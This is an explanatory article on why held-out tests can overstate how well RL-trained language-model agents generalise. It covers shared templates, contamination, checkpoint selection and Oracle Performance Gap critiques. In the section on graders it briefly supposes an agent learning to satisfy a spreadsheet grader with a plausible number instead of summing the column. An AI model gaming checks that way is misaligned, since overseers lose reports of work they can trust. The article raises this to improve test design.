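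| Stage | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| After SFT | 49.4 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.0 | 27.9 | 38.0 |

Yang and colleagues' result shows strong generalisation to new tasks of a familiar kind. They call their training tasks fully out-of-distribution because none came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, but both sets consist of command-line tasks with automatic checks, and the agent used the same harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) in training and testing. The 64.0% score is probably a little too high because it comes from the best of the checkpoints they tested on this benchmark. Between steps 20 and 60, scores ranged from 55.1% to 57.3%.

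Surge AI and Tencent started from the same model, so their results can be roughly compared. Tencent's training on command-line tasks raised the command-line score by about 20 points, while Surge AI's training on office work raised a similar score by about 3. Tencent also used many more tasks, so the difference isn't due only to the kind of task. Still, it suggests that training on the kind of task being tested is far more effective than relying on transfer from another kind.

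### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual way of testing this, which is to change a task's rules after training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on a card game that involves combining four numbers to make 24, and on following directions through a city. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the model gave directions by compass point. In the test, those cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the directions were relative, such as "left" and "right".

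In the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning but fell to 3.4% with SFT. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning but fell to 1.3% with SFT. The model had some SFT before reinforcement learning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers. Their tests changed rules and images within two tasks, so they provide little evidence about transfer from a kitchen to an online shop.

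In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to instructions that never changed during training. They trained models to play Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When told to use numbers instead, the models kept using the words. When the researchers gave the new instructions but still accepted the old commands, the models did almost as well as in training. They could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, much as the CoinRun agent still played well but ran past the coin.

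Lin and colleagues then replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated what each word meant. This largely fixed the problem with new instructions. When they also gave the models written reasoning to imitate, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on larger grids, puzzles with two boxes and harder card games. However, the reasoning came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, so the study shows that SFT can pass on a general skill, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning as the source of good examples.

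In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often give SFT much less data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8, but it used eight attempts per problem, while SFT normally used one correct solution. When SFT used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, it came close to the same result. With the same total number of attempts, including wrong ones, it matched reinforcement learning, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better.

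The best mixture took 90% of its examples from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues think more examples helped because they covered more of the rare ways to solve a problem. The experiment involved no interactive environments, so the result may not hold for agents.

The variety and source of the examples matter at least as much as the training method, so the original slogan is too simple. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. A model could do well on such a comparison without having learned anything that helps in a new environment.

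### Frontier models and the gap between training and real work

Results from small models, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that fails at most household tasks before training, provide little evidence of what frontier models can do. Frontier models are now very capable at programming and cybersecurity, and in 2026 they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Programmers increasingly describe the software they want and leave an agent to write the code.

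The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that these advances have changed other professions much less because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the real world. Robots can learn to walk in simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because, if the simulated forces are slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails with a real hammer.

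Lee argues that programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated for training. A program runs by the same rules in training as in use, and a computer can check a formal proof. Most other office work involves clients, colleagues and events that are almost impossible to simulate, so companies can't train models for it as quickly or cheaply. He therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions by 2027 or 2028.

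The comparison between Tencent and Surge AI supports part of this argument, since training on the same kind of task brought a much larger gain. The harness matters too. Yang and colleagues list a score of 54.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the harness they used for T1, and 77.3% in OpenAI's own. Other settings may also have differed, but a model's apparent ability can depend greatly on how it connects to its tools.

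The Llama agents trained on abstract box puzzles scored 13.0% on laboratory tasks, while those trained on realistic household tasks scored 10.0%. This counts against Lee's explanation, because if the match between training and real work were decisive, realistic environments should prepare an agent better than abstract ones. It is weak evidence about real work, though, because the laboratory was also a simulation. Surge AI's results are more relevant, since its model improved at software engineering without any training tasks in that field, but that improvement was also shown only on benchmarks.

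Unlike a robot learning in a simulator, a language model is pretrained on text about clients, contracts and office disputes, so it doesn't have to learn everything about people from simulated practice. AI may also be slow to change a profession for reasons unrelated to skill, such as legal liability or a lack of access to a company's records. To separate these barriers from the effect of training, researchers would need to give agents the same access and responsibilities in real workplaces and vary only how closely their training resembled the work.

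## How can a held-out test still hide the gap?

Keeping test tasks out of training stops an agent from scoring well by memorising those tasks. The score can still mislead if the test tasks resemble the training tasks too closely, if an average hides the tasks on which the agent fails, or if researchers use the test results to decide which version of the agent to report. The text a language model learned from before reinforcement learning may also have contained the test questions.

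### Shared templates, tools and apps

Developers often build a benchmark from templates, such as "add a meeting with [person] on [date]", and create many tasks from each one by changing the details. If they split the tasks at random into training and test sets, most test tasks share a template with a training task. An agent can pass such a test by learning the right sequence of clicks for each template.

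Mehta and colleagues point out that a held-out set from a single environment shares other regularities with the training set, such as the tools' input format and how the grading program reads results. A policy can exploit these without gaining a skill that works elsewhere. They therefore treat their 40 held-out office tasks only as a check that the training worked. The model's success rate rose much more on those tasks than on the five outside benchmarks.

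Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAG*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on six websites while writing instructions for a human user. Of their 174 test tasks, 159 share a template with a training task. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 13.8% of these and one of the 15 tasks with new templates. The same success rate would give about two successes in 15, so the result doesn't tell us whether new templates are harder for the agent. The agent's overall score of 13.2% mostly measures performance on familiar templates. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (2026), which studies agents that operate software through its screen, has a similar overlap, with 132 of its 155 test templates also occurring in training, but it treats the other 23 as a separate test set.

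Even a new template may involve a familiar app. AndroidWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, ties each task to one app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) added 41 other apps with the same functions, so an agent might have to set the same alarm in several clock apps. Eleven agents averaged a 38.7% success rate in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Giving five agents a list of sub-goals for each task raised success by 3.2 points in half of the app categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other half, so not knowing what to do doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

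Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task in every app, but some of the new apps may still be harder to use, which could lower an agent's score. In AppWorld, a collection of simulated everyday apps, one test set uses the same apps as training, while the other also requires two new ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 49% of the first set and 30% of the second. GPT-4o had presumably not trained on AppWorld, so the second set is probably just harder. A drop of the same size in an agent trained on AppWorld would therefore not be good evidence of poor generalisation.

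### Averages that hide failures on hard tasks

Suppose two agents take a test of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones:

| Agent | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average on this test | Average if half the tasks were hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 70% | 47.5% |
| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70% | 62.5% |

Both agents average 70%, but B solves five times as many of the hard tasks. Researchers trying to raise the average also have little reason to work on hard tasks. Doubling A's success on them, from 10% to 20%, would add only 2 points to its average, while raising its success on the easy tasks from 85% to 88% would add 2.4.

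A held-out test's average score can hide a model's failure on longer tasks. In Gan and colleagues' web tasks, the trained 9-billion-parameter model completed 13.2% of the test, about a third of the best frontier model's 37.4%. But on tasks that take more than eight steps, it almost never succeeded, while the frontier models completed 20% to 38%.

An average gain can hide differences between easy and hard questions. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on test questions without giving them the answers. The model answers each question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. When the researchers trained it separately on each of five difficulty levels, its accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest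 level but only 16.8 on the hardest.

Averages can also mislead in games and control tasks because rewards come on different scales. Multiplying every reward in one environment by ten doesn't change which policy is best there, but it can change which agent has the highest average across environments. Whiteson and colleagues found a case of this when they combined variants of three standard test problems. The agent with the highest average return did significantly worse than another when they counted how often each outscored the other in the same environment.

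### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

Researchers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, during training and usually report results for one of them. If they pick the one with the highest test score, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and the test has 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 5 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run solve many of the same tasks, so the real bias is usually smaller.

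*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares ways of training language models on mathematics and code. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, instead of the one reached after a fixed amount of training, raised scores by 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed. The paper notes that most other papers in the field don't state how they chose their checkpoints.

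*AIPO* (2026) chooses checkpoints without using the test set. It sets aside part of the training data, scores every method on it every ten steps and reports the checkpoint that did best there. The same precaution applies to learning rates, prompts and any other setting that researchers adjust after seeing results.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

A language model may have been trained on the test problems before reinforcement learning begins. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered only 2% correctly. By far the most likely explanation is that Qwen's pretraining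 data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

Such contamination can make a training method look better than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards, while Llama gained little or got worse. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped Qwen recall memorised answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format. The arithmetic problems differ from competition mathematics in ways other than being new, so memorisation may not fully explain the results.

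Contamination can be hard to detect. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) added five copies of two benchmarks' test questions to the start of a 25-billion-token training run (a token is a word or part of one). By the end of the run, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. They then trained both sets of models on separate, clean problems, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning, and the contaminated models pulled ahead by more than 2 points in nearly every case. Reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models a smaller advantage on similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of what they had learned applied beyond the leaked questions.

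Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, to a Qwen model during supervised fine-tuning. It then averaged 47.2%, against 38.4% after fine-tuning without the leak. Brief reinforcement learning on clean questions made the leak harder to detect with existing methods, but the score was still 45.6%.

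Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions is useful but not conclusive. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models did better on the public tasks, by up to 9.6 points, while one did 0.8 points worse. *MCP-Atlas* treats these differences as a reason to investigate, not as proof of contamination. The public tasks could be easier, but that wouldn't explain why the difference is about twice as large for OpenAI's models as for open-source ones.

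### Tuning methods to a few benchmarks

Environment overfitting, where a learning algorithm suits its test environment but not others, often comes from tuning. Researchers try many settings, then publish the version that works best. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues call the result method overfitting in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*.

Testing in one environment can also hide the value of a more adaptable method, as Whiteson and colleagues showed with tile coding. This standard technique divides the range of each measurement, such as a car's position, into cells, and it normally requires the range to be specified in advance. They wrote a version that adjusts the cells as new values appear. The adjustment has little benefit in a single environment, because a designer can find the range by trial and error and build it in.

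The researchers therefore created variants of Mountain Car and two other test problems, with different ranges, amounts of noise and starting positions. For each method, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 variants and tested the best combination on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat a version with a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and roughly matched a version given the correct range for each variant. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour adaptation, so the experiment is better evidence for their way of testing than for the algorithm.

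Testing a method with only one model and one benchmark can make it seem to work more widely than it does. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested Zuo and colleagues' label-free training on different combinations of models and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH-500, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on a set of logic problems. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.7 points on MATH-500 and nothing on the logic problems. The method relies on the model's most common answer, so the model can learn little when almost all its answers are wrong.

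### Training on the test set deliberately

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a way to check whether a held-out test still measures generalisation. They train one copy of a model on the benchmark's training set and another, the oracle, directly on its test set. They then score both on the test set and calculate the Oracle Performance Gap:

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

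Here P_oracle and P_train are the two copies' accuracies. In their view, a large gap means the test is a real challenge, while a gap near zero means the test set is redundant, because having seen the questions brings no advantage.

They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler are sets of mathematics problems, and HeadQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams. The table shows accuracy in percent.

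| Benchmark | Model | Before training | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
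| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

The gap was also small with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on medical and logic questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks do not adequately measure how well models trained by reinforcement learning generalise.

### What a gap near zero can mean

An OPG of zero doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is a poor test of generalisation, because a method that generalises perfectly also has an OPG of zero. Suppose agents in the ten-by-ten grid world train on 50 of the 99 possible goals and are tested on the other 49. An agent that learns to compare its position with the goal's scores 1.0 on the test whichever set it trains on, so its OPG is 0. An agent that stores a separate route for each goal scores 1.0 if it trains on the test goals and 0 if it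 trains on the others, so its OPG is 1. Both agents take the same test, which distinguishes them perfectly, so OPG depends on the learning method as well as the benchmark.

Chen and colleagues' own results show that these benchmarks can reveal a gap when the training set is small. They repeated the training on smaller parts of each training set and report that the OPG stayed low. But with a tenth of the data, the 3B model scored 82.95% on GSM8K and 62.98% on HeadQA, which gives OPGs of 5.7% and 6.8%. The gap almost disappeared with more training data, as it did in CoinRun with more levels.

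A small gap is also unsurprising where training has little effect. On MATH, reinforcement learning improved the 3B model by only 2.4 points, whether it used the training set or the test set. HeadQA is more informative because the gains were larger: the 7B model improved by 23.0 points with the training set and 23.4 with the test set. Training on other questions helped it almost as much as training on the test questions themselves. Some of this gain may have come from learning the format, since the 7B model did worse than the smaller one before training.

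The oracle may also learn little from the test questions. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on whether its answers were right, and Zuo and colleagues found that training on MATH-500 with the correct answers worked hardly better than training on it without them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding benchmark questions to the reinforcement learning data after clean SFT did not help the Qwen model, which scored 39.7% with them and 40.5% without them, but it raised a Llama model's score by 2.2 points.

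Contamination is a fourth possibility. If Qwen had already seen the test questions in pretraining, both copies had an advantage on them. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because training improved on the original model's performance, but Kocyigit and Yildirim found that later training can bring out leaked information. Llama-3-8B provides better evidence against contamination. Its gap on MATH was equally small (43.75% and 43.82%), and its close relative Llama-3.1-8B showed little sign of having memorised the problems.

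Reinforcement learning most plausibly generalised well to new questions from the same source. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on questions from a different source. The benchmarks still have some use, since the 7B model got more than half of the DeepScaler problems wrong.

### The comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues contrast these results with SFT, for which they report gaps of 5% to 36%. The table shows accuracy in percent.

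| Benchmark | Model | Before training | SFT on training set, answers only | SFT on training set, with reasoning | SFT on test set | Reported OPG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 17.20 | 31.02 | 40.00 | 22.45 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 23.60 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 16.83 | 64.82 | 68.05 | 4.75 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 19.71 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 8.51 | 22.57 | 27.03 | 16.50 |
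| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 12.57 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 10.45 | 41.22 | 54.96 | 25.00 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 12.80 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the training set made the model worse in every case. Even after SFT on the test questions, the 7B model scored 4.6 points below the original model on MATH. An oracle trained this way can't serve as an upper limit on performance if it does worse than the original model, so the gaps mostly reflect differences in how much SFT harmed the model.

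The two HeadQA scores for SFT on the test set are also identical to the untrained models' scores, to two decimal places. The wrong numbers may have been copied into the table, or the training may have had no effect. Either way, the HeadQA gaps for SFT are not reliable. The reported gaps use the version trained with written reasoning. With the answers-only version, the gap for the 7B model on MATH would be 63% instead of 35%.

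Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison because SFT improved their models. Including half of the test questions in the SFT data added 8.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama, much more than including them in the reinforcement learning data. The difference between the two methods therefore seems real, even though Chen and colleagues' SFT results are weak evidence for it.

### Testing by difficulty

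Chen and colleagues suspected that average scores were hiding a gap on hard problems. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, trained a copy of each model on each level, and scored every copy on the training problems from all five levels. The copies of the 7B model had similar averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on Level 5 problems, the copy trained on Level 5 scored 64.0%, while the copy trained on Level 1 scored 52.0%.

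But the 64.0% is a score on problems the model had practised. On new Level 5 problems, the two copies scored 52.5% and 50.0%. These scores imply that there were 40 such problems, so the copies differed by one problem. Most of the advantage on hard problems seems to come from ordinary overfitting. The advantage also suggests that reinforcement learning can benefit from having seen the test questions, even though the OPG on the full benchmarks is near zero.

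The researchers also conclude that training on hard problems helps with easy ones, but training on easy problems doesn't help with hard ones. They point out that the 7B copy trained on Level 5 scored 94.5% on Level 1, while the copy trained on Level 1 scored 52.0% on Level 5. But the untrained model had already scored 95.5% on Level 1 and 52.0% on Level 5, so the difference between the two copies' scores comes from the difficulty of the problems, not from training.

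Training on hard problems may have helped the 3B model more than training on easy ones. On 200 new problems spread evenly over the levels, the model averaged 69.0% without training, 72.0% after training on Level 1 and 78.5% after training on Level 5. But the researchers chose each trained checkpoint by its score on those same 200 problems, so the trained scores are probably a little too high.

### Testing on unfamiliar and counterfactual problems

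For the distribution test, Chen and colleagues used a language model to place 44,785 problems on a kind of map, with similar problems close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from one small area and tested on five groups at increasing distances from it. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
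|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The benefit shrank at every step for both models, which is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also describe the trained model's accuracy on the farthest group as collapsing below the untrained model's, but each group has only 80 problems, so the losses there amount to three problems for the 3B model and two for the 7B model. The results are good evidence that the benefit fades with distance, but not that training lowers accuracy on the farthest group.

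For the counterfactual test, Gemini changed a rule in each problem and worked out the new answer. One problem changes how to count the divisors of 12. The usual method adds 1 to each exponent in 2² × 3¹ and multiplies the results, giving 3 × 2 = 6, but the new rule adds them, giving 5. The trained model answered 6. Across the whole set, the 3B model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2% on ordinary problems, and the 7B model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8%.

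Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems can't explain most of the drop. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recite what they have memorised instead of reasoning. The divisor example fits that description, but the model may equally have failed to follow instructions, as the Sokoban models did when they kept using their old commands. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the untrained models do on the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused this weakness, left it unchanged or reduced it.

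## How should held-out tasks be designed to expose the gap?

Testing a maze-trained agent on new mazes changes the layout but keeps the rules, the usual route length and the scoring. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would perform on other tasks. Researchers can learn more from a series of tests that differ more and more from the training tasks, because the point at which scores drop shows how far the agent's skill extends.

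### A ladder of held-out tests

| Withheld from training | Example | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | New CoinRun levels | The agent did more than memorise its training levels | Whether it relies on something all the levels share, such as the coin's position |
| Combinations of known parts | A trip between two maze regions that no recording connects | The agent can join skills it learned separately | Whether it can join many of them |
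| Longer horizons | A goal 50 metres away after training within 10 metres | Errors don't build up too quickly as tasks get longer | Whether it can handle a different kind of task |
| Whole task families | Packing boxes after training on sorting and delivery | The skill isn't tied to the kinds of task in training | Whether it depends on the training environment's tools and grader |
| Whole environments with other graders | Software engineering after training on office work | The skill works with unfamiliar tools and another standard of success | Whether a language model met similar tasks in pretraining |

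The order reflects how much each test withholds, which doesn't always match its difficulty. A short task from a new family can be easier than a very long one from a familiar family.

Held-out tasks should ideally withhold one thing at a time, which OGBench's short recordings don't do. A combination test should use routes no longer than those in training. Researchers should also check whether the test is closed, meaning the agent can solve it without entering unfamiliar states, or open, meaning it can't.

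Held-out tasks should use a new grader because an agent can learn what its training grader accepts instead of how to do the task. If a spreadsheet grader checks only that the right cell contains a plausible total, an agent could learn to type in a number without adding up the column. It would then pass any held-out task with the same grader. Another team's grader might catch this by changing one figure in the column and checking that the total changes too.

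### One policy for every task

An agent can also fail a held-out test because it lacks information that no amount of skill could replace. To rule this out, Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a single policy should be optimal on all training and test tasks. If R*(c) is the best possible return in context c, there should be a policy π* with

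R(π*, c) = R*(c) for every c in C_train and C_test

Image classification meets this condition automatically, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. CoinRun's changing textures also meet it because they don't affect the best action.

A held-out task may change physics that the policy can't observe. Many simulated robots observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. A single observation of these is not enough to determine the strength of gravity, so a policy without memory has to act the same way in strong and weak gravity given the same observation, even if the best actions differ.

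For example, suppose gravity g is either 1 or 2, the agent chooses a force u for each push, and each push earns a reward of 1 − (u − g)². The best force is then g. The table shows the average reward per push in an episode of ten pushes.

| Policy | g = 1 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always push with a force of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always push with a force of 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Observe g and match it | 1 | 1 |
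| Push with 1.5, work out g from the movement, then match it | 0.975 | 0.975 |

An agent that trains only with g = 1 learns to push with a force of 1. If the test uses g = 2, its gap is 1.0. A better learning method could close only part of that gap, even though it looks like severe overfitting, because a policy that has no memory and can't observe g can average at most 0.75 over the two settings.

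To fix this, a designer can supply the missing information by adding g to the observation, which Irpan and Song consider impractical in general, or by giving the policy a memory. They cite Peng and colleagues, who trained a robot policy with memory under varied physics and found that it stored the current physical settings in its internal state.

Missing information may partly explain some published results. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, PPO's success dropped on the one-legged Hopper, and its network had no memory with which to work out the current mass or friction.

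### When the agent has to adapt

Taken literally, the principle is too strict for an agent that must find something out. The agent with memory still loses 0.25 points on its first push, so it isn't optimal in either setting. Any test in which the agent must give up reward to explore violates the principle in the same way, because a policy given the answer in advance would do better. Irpan and Song don't seem to apply the principle this literally, since they accept memory as a fix. They also allow that the policy with the best average may be good enough in practice, although it complicates the theory.

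A fairer standard is the best return available to a policy that starts with the same information as the agent. In the example, this is 0.975 per push. Nobody can calculate it for most realistic tasks, but researchers can estimate it roughly by testing people who start without instructions. They can also train a copy of the agent on the test tasks, as Chen and colleagues do for their Oracle Performance Gap, though the copy may memorise answers and set the standard too high.

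A task family can also satisfy the principle and still be useless as a test. Irpan and Song construct one in which a hash function scrambles each state before the agent sees it. One policy is optimal for every task, but finding it requires reversing the hash, which would take an unrealistic amount of experience. An agent could still memorise the solution to each training task. It therefore helps to check that some agent can learn the test tasks.

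### Regimes and horizons in MAGMA-Bench

Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, cover every step of the ladder except a new environment with another grader. In their benchmark, a language model directs one to three simulated robots, which carry out skills such as taking, placing or cleaning an object. There are 99 tasks in 12 families, such as laundry and delivery:

- In-domain: 74 tasks are new instances of task structures from training.
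- Compositional: 15 tasks combine familiar mechanisms in a way that training never did within that family.
- Held-out: 10 tasks belong to Packaging, a family that training left out entirely.

Each task comes in several conditions, with or without disturbances such as failed grasps, and in three wordings. This makes 1,254 episodes.

Bernat and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by supervised fine-tuning on 261,646 example decisions. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so the results illustrate the test design but don't show how well an agent trained by reinforcement learning would generalise.

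After training, the model succeeded in 38.2% of in-domain episodes, 33.3% of compositional ones and 24.0% of Packaging ones. The difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. The drop from in-domain to Packaging is larger, but it comes from only ten tasks in one family, so it may not be typical of new families.

The regimes also differ in task length and number of robots. Packaging has a relatively large share of the longest tasks. If the model had matched its average success rate for tasks of each length, it would have succeeded in about 33% of Packaging episodes, so length may explain some of the drop. But Packaging uses only one robot, while many in-domain tasks use two or three, and the trained model does much worse with several robots. Comparing only one-robot tasks might therefore show a larger drop.

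The untrained model, which serves as a baseline, solved only 13 of the 1,254 episodes. Even if all 13 were in Packaging, training would still have raised its success there by at least 15 points. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the command format, which the study doesn't separate from skill at the tasks.

Bernat and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of successful skills in an expert's solution, so a task doesn't count as longer just because an agent is inefficient. The table shows results in percent for all regimes together.

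| Skills required | Success before training | Success after training | Sub-goals completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 2.4 | 72.7 | 80.4 |
| 16–30 | 1.7 | 39.3 | 66.6 |
| 31–45 | 1.6 | 32.4 | 52.7 |
| 46–65 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 53.4 |
| 66–90 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |

Success would fall with length even if the model were equally reliable at every step. If it completes each skill with probability p, it completes n skills in a row with probability pⁿ. A success rate of 72.7% over 12 or 13 skills implies that p is about 0.975, which would give a success rate of about 14% over 78 skills. The trained model did better than that on the longest tasks, so the table is not evidence that its individual decisions get worse as a task goes on.

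The horizon bands are also an imperfect test of generalisation to longer tasks. The program that produced the training examples kept adding requests until a task needed more than 40 decisions, so the shorter bands lie within the training range. The steep drop between the first two bands therefore reflects how well the model learned tasks of the lengths it trained on, rather than how well it generalises to longer ones. Training only on tasks of up to 15 skills would give a cleaner test.

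Splitting the results by number of robots shows the gap more clearly. On tasks without disturbances, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with one robot and 74.3% with several. The fine-tuned Qwen model succeeded in 67.6% with one robot but only 11.4% with several. Each figure comes from only about 35 episodes, but a difference of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance.

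Memory matters here, as in the gravity example. When Bernat and colleagues limited another model, gpt-oss-20b, to the last eight messages, its success rate on undisturbed tasks fell from 5.7% to 1.0%.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by withholding the rules and the goal. It consists of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent must explore, work out what counts as success and plan how to achieve it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), people can solve every game. Anyone can play some of them online, but the scores below for commercial models come from semi-private games, which are unpublished but normally have to be sent to the company that runs the model being tested.

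ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives scores in percent. The first row comes from ARC Prize, and the others are from its December results, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

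| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its headline, because the adapter mainly gives the model access to its own earlier reasoning. Under the principle of unchanged optimality, the difference of about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra probably reflects lost information rather than a failure to generalise, since the games are equally unfamiliar with both harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

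The near-perfect scores are strong evidence that frontier models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But we can't calculate a generalisation gap, because there is no training score to compare with and outsiders don't know how much practice the models had on similar games.

An agent can adapt to these games without changing its network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that tries a few actions at a time and records in files the rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without internet access or training its weights on the test games.

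### What researchers should report

Because averages can hide failures, researchers should report success separately for each difficulty level and each horizon range. They should also report training scores beside test scores, to show whether a policy that fails on long test tasks ever learned to do long tasks in training.

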